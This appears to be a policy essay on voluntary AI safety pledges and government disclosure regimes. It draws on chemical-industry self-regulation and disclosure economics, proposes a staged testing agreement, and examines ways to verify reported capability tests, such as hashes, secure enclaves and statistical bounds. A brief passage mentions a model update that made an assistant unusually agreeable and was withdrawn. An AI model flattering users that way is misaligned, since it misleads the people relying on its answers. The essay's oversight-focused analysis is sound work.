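AI pledges are only a few years old, so researchers have had more time and better data to study voluntary promises in other industries. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care program in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and surveys showed that much of the public blamed the whole industry for the failings of individual companies.

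Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the ten principles and six codes of its Responsible Care programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had expelled nobody for poor performance when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

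King and Lenox could measure conduct because US law had, since 1987, required large plants to report their toxic emissions to a public database, whether or not they belonged to the association. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms over ten years, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. A plant with expected emissions of 100 units and actual emissions of 130 would count as dirty, even if a bigger plant emitted 500.

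They found that dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. One explanation is that membership gave poor performers some cover, since outsiders could not easily tell them from good ones. Members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

That last result is uncertain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox's conclusion that the programme did not make members improve faster is better supported. Later estimates that tried to correct for which firms chose to join put members' toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% above that of comparable plants.

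Total toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but companies outside Responsible Care improved at least as fast as its members. A trade association could have cited the industry-wide decline and implied that the program caused it.

The association later changed the programme. According to an industry statement in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new management system had replaced the old codes, and a mandatory security programme included third-party verification. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

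### The 33/50 programme and the firms already improving

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a different design in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies could set their own targets, and the agency offered publicity and certificates. It did not penalise companies that refused to join or later dropped out.

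EPA (1999) records that only 13% of eligible companies joined (1,294 in all), but their plants accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 total of releases and transfers. The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. By 1995 participants had cut their releases and transfers by 64%, compared with 40% for non-participants. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could compare with the 1988 baseline, 593 met or exceeded their pledges and 186 did not.

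The difference between 64% and 40% looks like a success for the programme. But the baseline is three years older than the programme, and the companies that later joined were already cutting faster:

| Period | Participants' cut | Non-participants' cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the programme | 20.5% | 7.1% |
| 1990–1995 | 54.6% | 35.8% |

Participants' average yearly cuts rose from about 11% to about 15%, while non-participants' rose from about 4% to about 9%, a slightly larger increase. This rough calculation ignores differences in chemicals and production, so it can't prove that the programme had no effect. It does show that the headline comparison mostly reflects which companies joined.

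Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared plants within companies that had joined a voluntary EPA program. Some of these plants had made their own commitment to the EPA and others had not. Across 2,034 plants, a plant's commitment was not associated with lower emissions. However, if a company's pledge also led its uncommitted plants to cut back, the comparison would miss that effect. Vidovic and Khanna also describe the results of earlier studies as mixed, including one that found lower emissions at participating plants.

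Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, so a simple comparison could make it look worse than it was, while 33/50 attracted companies that were already improving, which made it look too good. A researcher who finds that signatories of an AI pledge behave better than other developers would face the same difficulty with much less data. No public database covers dangerous test results at every AI developer as the toxics database covered emissions at large plants. The chemical studies depended on a disclosure law that applied to both members and non-members.

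### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary pledges, including several people who spoke to Transformer in 2024, argue that pledges are quick to arrange and let policymakers try out rules before putting them into statute. California offers some evidence for this. Its 2025 law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks much like those they had earlier promised in Seoul. That sequence is consistent with legislators having copied from companies' early drafts, but the law could also have passed without the pledges.

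Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international scientific report published before the Seoul summit, welcomed the commitments made there but said they would "obviously" need regulatory measures alongside them. Many supporters of pledges see them as a step toward law.

Companies and governments may stop at that stage. The chemical association was originally meant to protect its members from harmful regulation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can do this by improving public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem. Vidovic and Khanna cite research suggesting that firms join voluntary programmes partly to discourage campaigners from lobbying for stricter rules. In AI, the 2023 pledges were to last only until regulation replaced them, yet more than three years later the main federal arrangements are still voluntary. The pledges may have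 delayed regulation, but Congress might have passed nothing without them.

The 33/50 figures allow a crude comparison of pledges with law. Two of the programme's 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and the United States was phasing them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Between 1990 and 1995, releases and transfers of those two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the other 15 and 25% for chemicals outside the programme. The groups differ in many ways, such as how easily firms could find substitutes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a ban, but they make it hard to believe that voluntary requests worked as well as a legal deadline.

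Whether a pledge helps may depend on how seriously companies take the threat of law behind it. The Tuck School of Business article finds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute twice shared its assessment of a member with the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 have no such federal regulator behind their promises.

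## Why developers hold back and why disclosure comes in stages

Of the sixteen companies behind the White House commitments, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly shown by the end of 2024 that they were sharing information with the US government. An official could have treated the other fourteen companies' silence as bad news. Two economics papers from 1981 imply that, under certain conditions, the official would have been right, and companies would then have had little reason to stay silent.

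### What a regulator can infer from silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague about the number, but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to give the true number.

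Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm and its regulator.

Suppose a model's danger can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all five equally likely. The regulator sets restrictions to match its estimate of the danger, and every developer wants restrictions as loose as possible. A developer can prove its level at no cost or say nothing. If the regulator starts by reading silence as average, developers at levels 0 and 1 gain by speaking, which changes the average of those that remain silent:

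| Round | Silent levels | Regulator's estimate for a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Nobody |

Only a developer at level 4 gains nothing by disclosing its level, so the regulator can infer level 4 from silence. Economists call this unravelling. The rounds only set out the reasoning step by step, and a regulator who understood it would take silence to mean level 4 from the start.

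In the setting Grossman studied, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. If AI developers were in the same position, governments could prosecute false statements and rely on the companies to disclose out of self-interest.

Developers are not quite in that position, because Grossman's argument covers claims that an outsider can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond. He excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because nobody can say exactly what "best" means, and "our model is safe" has the same problem. For qualities that are hard to check, he suggests a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers would then treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. A developer could likewise promise to compensate victims if its model broke into their networks. But this works poorly for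 the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

Milgrom points out another strong assumption, which is that the decision-maker can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An AI developer would have to prove that its report is complete as well as correct.

### Why some developers can stay silent

Disclosure can be expensive. A detailed test report might show competitors how a company trains its models, or delay a launch while officials read it. In 1983, Verrecchia added a fixed cost to this kind of disclosure model. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises his finding that a higher cost raises the standard news must meet before a company will release it.

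In the example, suppose that disclosing burdens a developer as much as restrictions 1.2 levels tighter would. When the regulator estimates that silent developers are at level 2, a developer at level 0 still gains by disclosing, but one at level 1 does not. Once developers at level 0 have disclosed, the estimate for those still silent rises to 2.5, and developers at level 1 disclose too. The estimate is now 3, so a developer at level 2 could improve it by only one level, which is less than the burden of disclosing, and developers at levels 2, 3 and 4 all stay silent. If the burden fell to 0.6 levels, disclosure would continue until only developers at levels 3 and 4 were silent.

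A government can therefore get more disclosure by making it safer and easier, for instance through a secure channel and a standard form. Better tests may also help by giving developers more precise information. According to Richarson, Verrecchia later found that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information does them more harm. Zhu, in lecture slides on the 1983 model, suggests that trade secrets may lose value as they age and that this could help explain why some companies report late. A developer might therefore be willing to describe last year's training methods, but the description would have been more useful to officials a year earlier.

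A silent developer may also have nothing to report, a possibility that Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose only 50 of 100 developers have tested their models, ten at each danger level, and the regulator can't tell which ones they are. The 50 untested models have an average danger of 2. Developers that found levels 0, 1 or 2 disclose, while the twenty that found 3 or 4 hide among the untested. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is then

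(50 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 4) / 70 ≈ 2.43

A developer at level 4 gets restrictions meant for level 2.43 without lying. Developers can also hide bad test results by staying silent, because the tests might have been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller's results were bad or inconclusive.

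A duty to test changes this even if it doesn't require anyone to publish results. Suppose it raises the number of developers that have tested from 50 to 90, with 18 at each level. If developers at levels 3 and 4 all stayed silent, the regulator would estimate a silent developer's level at about 3.17, so those at level 3 would now do better to disclose. Among those that had tested, only developers at level 4 would stay silent, and the regulator would treat a silent developer as a 3.29. If every developer had tested, and the regulator knew it, it would again treat a silent developer as a 4.

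The regulator has to know that tests took place, so each developer should at least report the date and type of every test. The duty to test also has to specify how much elicitation it requires, or a quick test would satisfy it. A duty to disclose results without a duty to test could discourage testing, since a developer could avoid running a test if it feared what the test might show.

Officials also have limited time. In one version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the seller shows the most favourable ones. If a developer has run 40 tests and an agency can study only five, the agency will probably see the five with the most reassuring results. It can infer that the other 35 results are no better than the worst of the five, but not how bad they are. It would learn more by choosing the five tests itself.

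Finally, people may trust silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had laboratory subjects play a simple disclosure game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high, so a fully sceptical receiver would take silence to mean 1.

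Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. These were laboratory subjects playing for small sums, and an experienced regulator might do better. But a regulator seldom gets the feedback that might teach it scepticism, because nobody tells it what an unreported test found. If the regulator in the costless example always took silence to mean level 2.5, developers at levels 3 and 4 would stay silent, and it would underestimate their danger by one level on average.

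### How early openness can bring stricter terms

The models so far involve a single disclosure decision. A developer that deals with the same government for years also has to consider how officials will use the information in later dealings.

If a Soviet factory exceeded its target, planners could raise the next year's target, so a capable factory had reason to produce less than it could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner and a firm over two periods. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner does not, so it offers a bonus for output, observes what the firm produces, and then sets new terms.

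A high-productivity firm keeps more profit when the planner thinks it probably has low productivity. To persuade such a firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer better terms in the first period than it would if there were no second. Freixas and colleagues assume that the planner can't commit in advance to how it will revise the terms, which they consider more realistic than assuming it can. They also expect some form of the effect in any long relationship where one side knows more than the other. Using a related model, Laffont and Tirole found in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985) that no first-period scheme could fully separate the different types of agent.

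A developer can face the ratchet in two ways. A company that produces an excellent 200-page test report in a week shows officials that they could ask for one every week. A company that searches hard for a dangerous ability and discovers one may face tighter rules than a competitor that never looked.

Suppose full disclosure this year would earn a developer $30 million in goodwill and faster reviews (the numbers here are invented). The government would then probably tighten its terms, costing the developer $20 million a year for the next three years. The developer would lose $30 million overall, ignoring discounting, so it submits a report with little detail. If the government could credibly promise to keep its terms unchanged for the first two of those years, the later cost would fall to $20 million, and the developer would gain $10 million overall from full disclosure.

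The promise can be partial. Baron and Besanko found in 1985 that a regulator could get firms to reveal their private information in the first period if it committed to treating them fairly in the second and the firms committed to staying.

### What the government has to promise

A disclosure agreement is therefore a bargain in which the government makes promises too. The developer needs some assurance that officials will keep its information secret, protect its trade secrets, limit what they do with the findings, and still honour the terms after an election. It can ask the same three questions about each of these promises that officials ask about the developer's promises.

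A developer cannot easily verify that an agency has kept its promise of secrecy. If a competitor learns about a new training method, the developer may suspect the agency, but the leak could have come from a former employee. A log of which officials opened each file would help to trace the leak. Trade secrets also need a rule about outsiders, because a consultant who helps the agency with a test in March may be working for a competitor in June.

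A government can protect technical findings without hiding the whole process. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, under which the government has for decades published thresholds such as encryption key length while keeping its assessment methods classified. She argues that classification should not hide the existence, duration or outcome of a review.

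Restraint is harder, because officials cannot credibly promise to ignore a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and should not do so. The government can instead promise to follow a procedure. It could keep a developer's terms fixed for a year unless a test crosses an agreed threshold, and specify in advance which extra safeguards would then apply. The developer would then know how its own evidence might change the terms, which the Soviet firm did not. The government could also agree not to penalise a developer for an ability it reported promptly, while keeping the power to penalise it for hiding one.

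The review under Executive Order 14409 requires "appropriate" protections for developers, but its detailed terms are secret. De Mooy, writing while officials were finishing the framework, complains that nobody has defined when the 30-day period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends. She proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. An understaffed agency might then run out of time and let a dangerous model through. But without a limit, a developer that asks for a review can't know how long a delay it is accepting.

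Developers also have a recent reason to worry about how officials might use what they learn. According to De Mooy, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days this summer. She doesn't claim that anything Anthropic had disclosed caused the shutdown, but a competitor might still consider it when deciding how much to show the government.

Continuity is probably the weakest of the government's promises. A developer that hands over its records in 2027 can't know who will run the agency in 2029. CAISI and its partners have already rewritten their agreements once. An agreement could require six months' notice before either side withdraws and make the agency return or destroy the records, but officials would still remember what they had read. A statute would last longer than an agency's promise, but a later Congress could change it.

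### What starting small can reveal

When neither side trusts the other, they can begin with something that neither would mind losing. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who each have private information about themselves. They jointly decide how much is at stake over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the equilibrium Watson studies, the partners start with low stakes.

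*Starting Small and Commitment*, a companion paper, examines equilibria in which the stakes grow over time, good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. The paper contrasts this quick separation with the outcome of the 1999 model, which uses a strong test of whether partners would want to renegotiate. This gives a government some reason to fix the schedule in advance and make it hard to reopen.

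The obvious difficulty is that a dishonest partner may keep its small promises and wait for a large one to break. Suppose that cheating would earn a developer $10 million at the first stage and that the relationship would then end. If it could earn $100 million by cheating at the second stage, it would wait. If it values a dollar at the next stage at 90 cents today, it will cheat at once only if the stakes grow by less than about 11% per stage. At that rate, the stakes would take about 22 steps to grow from $10 million to $100 million. (The arithmetic ignores anything the developer earns by cooperating in the meantime, which would make waiting even more attractive.)

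No government will go through 22 stages before it sees an important model, so an early stage has to ask for something that a company with a secret would be harmed by providing straight away. The request should also resemble what the government eventually wants. An agency learns more by testing one unreleased model than by reading five brochures, just as a buyer learns more about a supplier from a small order of the part it needs than from a small order of a different part.

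Officials can learn something from a stage only if the developer has to do something by a set date, someone outside the company checks whether it did, and the next step depends on what that person saw. The IRA destroyed weapons in October 2003, but Trimble's step depended on details that the observer had promised to keep secret. The Accord's December milestones have dates, but nothing in the published terms depends on meeting them.

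### A four-stage agreement

The following agreement is invented. It assumes a government that buys AI systems and has a capable testing agency but no legal power to stop a release.

| Stage and date | Evidence | Observer | If the developer delivers | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Day 30 after signing | A list of its models above an agreed size, including internal ones, with the date and type of each dangerous-capability test | The agency, which publicly confirms receipt | The government fixes its reporting terms for a year, except for findings above an agreed threshold | The agency announces the missed date, and stage 2 does not open |
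| 2. Day 90 | Full results and test conditions for one released model, which the agency chooses | The agency, which repeats a sample of the tests | The developer becomes eligible for small government contracts | The developer has 30 days to explain, then repeats the stage with two models |
| 3. 30 days before anyone outside the research team uses the next large model | The model itself, with named safeguards turned off | The agency and an outside evaluator from a list that both sides accept | The agency gives a written decision within 30 days | The 30-day clock does not start, and government departments may not buy the model |
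| 4. Day 365, then every year | The model list and incident log, alongside internal records | An outside reviewer, who publishes whether they match | The developer becomes eligible for large contracts | A trustee keeps the developer's deposit, and the developer returns to stage 1 |

At stage 1, developers disclose the dates of tests but not their results, which places little burden on an honest company. This also prevents a developer from later hiding a bad result by leaving open whether it ran the test. At stage 2, the agency chooses the model because the developer would otherwise choose its most reassuring one. The model is already on sale, so the results should contain fewer valuable secrets.

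Stage 3 is the first to cover something the public can't try. The deadline runs from first use outside the research team, so that it also covers internal models. Stage 4 is the only one meant to find what the developer left out.

Officials can learn much more from some stages than from others. In the next table, which also uses invented figures, officials start with an estimated probability of 0.5 that the developer is sincere. Each percentage is a share of the developers that have reached that stage.

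| Stage | Sincere developers that pass | Insincere developers that pass | Estimate after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 95% | 70% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 0.91 |

Officials learn very little from stage 1, because almost any company can write a list. They learn the most from stage 3. About a quarter of sincere developers would fail at some stage, perhaps because of a late file or a broken test, so a company should be able to recover from a first failure.

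### How staging becomes symbolic

Dividing an agreement into stages achieves little if the government gives away most of the reward at the beginning. Suppose that the four stages cost an honest developer $2 million, $5 million, $40 million and $15 million, and that the government's contracts and other favours are worth $100 million in total:

| Stage | Cost to an honest developer | Front-loaded reward | Matched reward |
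|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $80 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $40 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| 4 | $15 million | $10 million | $35 million |

With the front-loaded rewards, a developer can submit its list, collect $80 million and leave with a $78 million profit. The remaining stages would cost $60 million and earn only $20 million, so even an honest company that cared mainly about money would stop. The government would have paid most of the reward while its estimate of the developer's sincerity was still 0.52.

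With the matched rewards, an honest developer gains something at every stage. A developer with a dangerous secret would stop after stage 2, with a profit of $8 million, because stage 3 would lead to a delay costing it $200 million. That profit is a small price for the government to pay to learn that the developer would not continue. The government shouldn't withhold all the rewards until stage 4, though, because the developer would then have to spend $62 million before receiving anything, and would be trusting officials who might have left by then.

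Publicity is especially easy to front-load. A company that signs a pledge beside a president gets publicity that day, and officials can't take it back if the company later fails to deliver. Officials could hold the ceremony after stage 3 instead, but a politician who wants an announcement before an election may refuse to wait.

An agreement can also have too many easy steps. A developer might appoint a contact person in January, publish a statement of principles in March and hold a workshop in May, all on time, while the date for handing over an unreleased model is "to be agreed". Officials may then feel that the relationship is going well, although a company planning to hide its next model would have taken the same steps.

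Even a well-designed third stage may never take place. As its date approaches, the developer might ask for two more months, and an agency that has spent a year on the relationship has good reasons to agree, because refusing might end its access. The agreement could allow one postponement of a fixed length, require the agency to announce the delay publicly, and suspend the next reward until the developer delivers.

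## Testing whether a disclosed capability is reported correctly

Suppose a developer tells a testing agency that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. The agency has to check whether the developer tested the same model it will release, whether the test took place as described, and whether the result is strong enough to support the word "cannot".

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out much the same requirements for countries that want to test each other's models. They write that self-reported results alone provide very little confidence. They had hostile governments in mind, so some of the obstacles they describe should be smaller when a government is testing the models of a company that has to obey its laws.

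### Matching the released model to the tested one

A cryptographic hash, the short code described in the first section, lets a developer commit itself to a set of weights without showing them to anyone. With invented dates, the procedure would go like this:

1. On 1 March the developer loads the weights, perhaps two terabytes of numbers, onto the machine that will run the test.
2. A standard program such as SHA-256 reads the whole file and produces a code of 64 characters.
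3. The agency records the code and the date. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same code.
4. The agency tests the model.
5. On 1 April the developer launches its product, and someone runs the same program on the weights that serve customers.
6. If the codes match, the weights are identical. If they differ, at least one number has changed.

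If the developer alone runs the program in steps 2 and 5, it could compute the code from the tested file and serve customers from another one. The agency therefore needs either an inspector at the machine or hardware that can confirm what has been loaded.

A mismatch doesn't show whether the developer spent an hour fixing a formatting fault or three months training the model on cyberattacks. This is a practical problem because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest tamper-proof audit trails, which record each change and could show that the released model is the tested one with only a few alterations. An agreement could then require a new test once the changes passed a set limit. That limit would be hard to choose, since a short round of training on the right examples can greatly change a model's behaviour.

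### What a matching code leaves out

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that a hosted model's behavior depends not only on its weights but also on hidden instructions from the provider (the system prompt), search tools, misuse filters, settings, serving software and hardware. Providers often change these without changing the model's name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so a researcher who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier couldn't know whether the results still applied.

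For the claim about company networks, tools are probably the most important omission. The model might fail every attempt in March with only a terminal, then succeed in May with a network scanner and a way to keep notes. The claim would then be false, even though the weights would still match the hash.

The developer could instead hash the whole configuration by listing the codes for the weights, system prompt, tools and filters and then hashing the list. Something similar is already in commercial use. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft cloud service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. But correcting a typo in the prompt would break the match just as adding a hacking tool would, and customers can add their own tools, which no list covers.

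Mismatches would also be common. Ristea and Mavroudis tracked an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, making 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. The identifier changed for all six, including dated versions that are supposed to be fixed. Many of the changes may have been harmless updates to the serving software, so the result is weak evidence that the models' abilities changed. But an agreement should probably specify which changes require a new test, such as new weights or new tools, or the agency will spend its time on trivial changes.

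If the agency has no access to the servers, it can send questions to the public product and compare the answers with those of the tested model. Researchers have developed this method mainly to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly run a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a third of the audited services offering Llama, Meta's openly published model, deviated from the reference weights. A service running the advertised model can also appear to deviate, because providers choose their own settings for randomness and repetition and usually don't document them (*API-TAIL*, 2026).

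Tests can also miss a dishonest service. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method reliably catches a determined provider, which might use a different model for only some requests, for example. The most sensitive method compares the probabilities that the service's model assigns to each possible next word with those from a reference copy, so it requires both that copy and a provider willing to reveal the probabilities. An agency that kept access to the model it tested would at least have the reference copy.

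### Repeating the test

The agency can check reported results by repeating some of the work. Suppose the developer submits 100 results and has falsified 10 of them. If the agency repeats 10 at random, it has a 67% chance of including at least one falsified result, and repeating 20 raises the chance to 90%. It should choose its sample only after the developer has submitted all 100.

If an agency repeats a developer's test and gets a different result, the developer may still have reported honestly, because a model can respond differently each time. For example, the developer might see no successes in 20 attempts and the agency might see one in 20. The agency also needs to use the same prompts, tools and time limits, which is a good reason for an agreement to require developers to disclose them with every score.

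Repetition is poor at revealing results that the developer left out. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research showing that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best scorer. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could do the reverse. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a series of 50 attempts has a 7.7% chance of containing no success. A developer that runs five such series has a 33% chance of getting at least one clean series, which it can then report truthfully. To prevent this, the developer could register the number of attempts with the agency before it starts. (Finding tests or models that a developer never mentioned is a separate problem, and the next section deals with it.)

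### Secure hardware

Sometimes the developer doesn't want to share its weights for fear of losing them, and the evaluator doesn't want to share its test questions for fear that the developer will train the model on them. A secure enclave can help. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also prove to an outsider which software is running inside, a procedure called remote attestation.

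Trask and colleagues describe how the two sides would use an enclave:

1. When making the chip, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into it. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software that it loads, and the chip signs the resulting codes.
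3. Each side compares these codes with the ones it expects, ideally after building the same software from public source code. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down.

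*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the check on the model's identity. In its design, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. The developer later serves customers from another enclave, which runs only weights that match the log. Together, these steps would show that the released weights are the ones that got the score.

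The prototype ran a small Llama model. Generating 100,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) cost $5.80 inside the enclave, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs these models. Most of the difference arose because the enclave ran on general-purpose processors. The enclave also needed a compressed version of the model, which answered 51.4% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An agency that tested only the compressed version might have underestimated the full model's capability, even if every hash matched and every signature was valid.

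GPUs with built-in enclaves have since removed much of that overhead. Nvidia made this feature generally available on its H100 chip in June 2024, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine with eight newer chips and found that a well-configured enclave slowed a model by about 1–3%. Poor configurations slowed it by 30–40%, and using an enclave slowed training by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the enclave was secure. They also tested a single machine, while the largest models may need several.

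### The 2026 demonstration

In 2024, OpenMined, which builds privacy software, tried the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, they used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test set had five rows.

Google DeepMind announced a more serious attempt in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum). Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, give the technical details. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, inside an enclave on an H100 chip. It used questions that no model had ever processed, on hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own separate set of questions. The paper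 reports that the procedure worked but doesn't give the model's scores.

Three weaknesses remained. Google did not rewrite the model's software to use only open code, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating-system image. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave's security depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. In this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. A government could ask for a different cloud provider, though a developer might not want its weights on a competitor's machines.

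Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, not computing cost. Others are also working on the method. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on secure evaluations. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave provider, describes a design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors observe and alter a model's internal activity without taking the weights away.

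It is less clear whether the chips would withstand a serious attack. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips had not had enough real-world testing, and that Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks. They estimated that the technology for matching a tested model to a deployed one was one to four years away. The chips may well be good enough already for a company under ordinary legal supervision.

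### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the agency rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines it as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. An honest developer can always prove a true statement this way, and no developer can produce a convincing proof of a false one.

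The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then runs the agreed test and expresses the model's calculations as equations. It uses these equations to compute a short proof that weights matching the commitment give the stated score on the stated questions. The agency can check the proof without repeating the test or seeing the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated such proofs on a sample of real-world models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) adapts the approach to language model training, and its proofs can compare two states of a model. That might eventually help a developer prove how its released model relates to the tested one.

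Computing time is the main obstacle, since Schnabl and colleagues describe these proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the test it covered (an invented figure), a one-hour test would take about six weeks to prove. The design by South and colleagues also makes the questions public, so the developer could train on them. In tests like the network break-in, the model's next step also depends on what the practice network sends back, and a proof about the model's calculations does not show that the network was realistic. Enclaves look much closer to practical use for the kind of test that governments care about most.

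### What fifty failures show

Even an authentic test may not support the developer's claim. No matter how many times the model fails, the failures only limit how often it is likely to succeed, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Suppose the model makes 50 independent attempts and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 50 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

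(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The model could still succeed in about 6% of attempts. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figure.) At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
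| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost none |

Government tests of long tasks often have few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If it was 20%, there was an 11% chance that all ten attempts would fail, and in that case the developer could have reported that the model had never completed the attack.

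The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a faulty tool made every attempt fail, the agency would learn no more from 50 failures than from one. Fifty attempts at one network also provide little evidence about other networks, so the agency would usually learn more from five attempts at each of ten networks.

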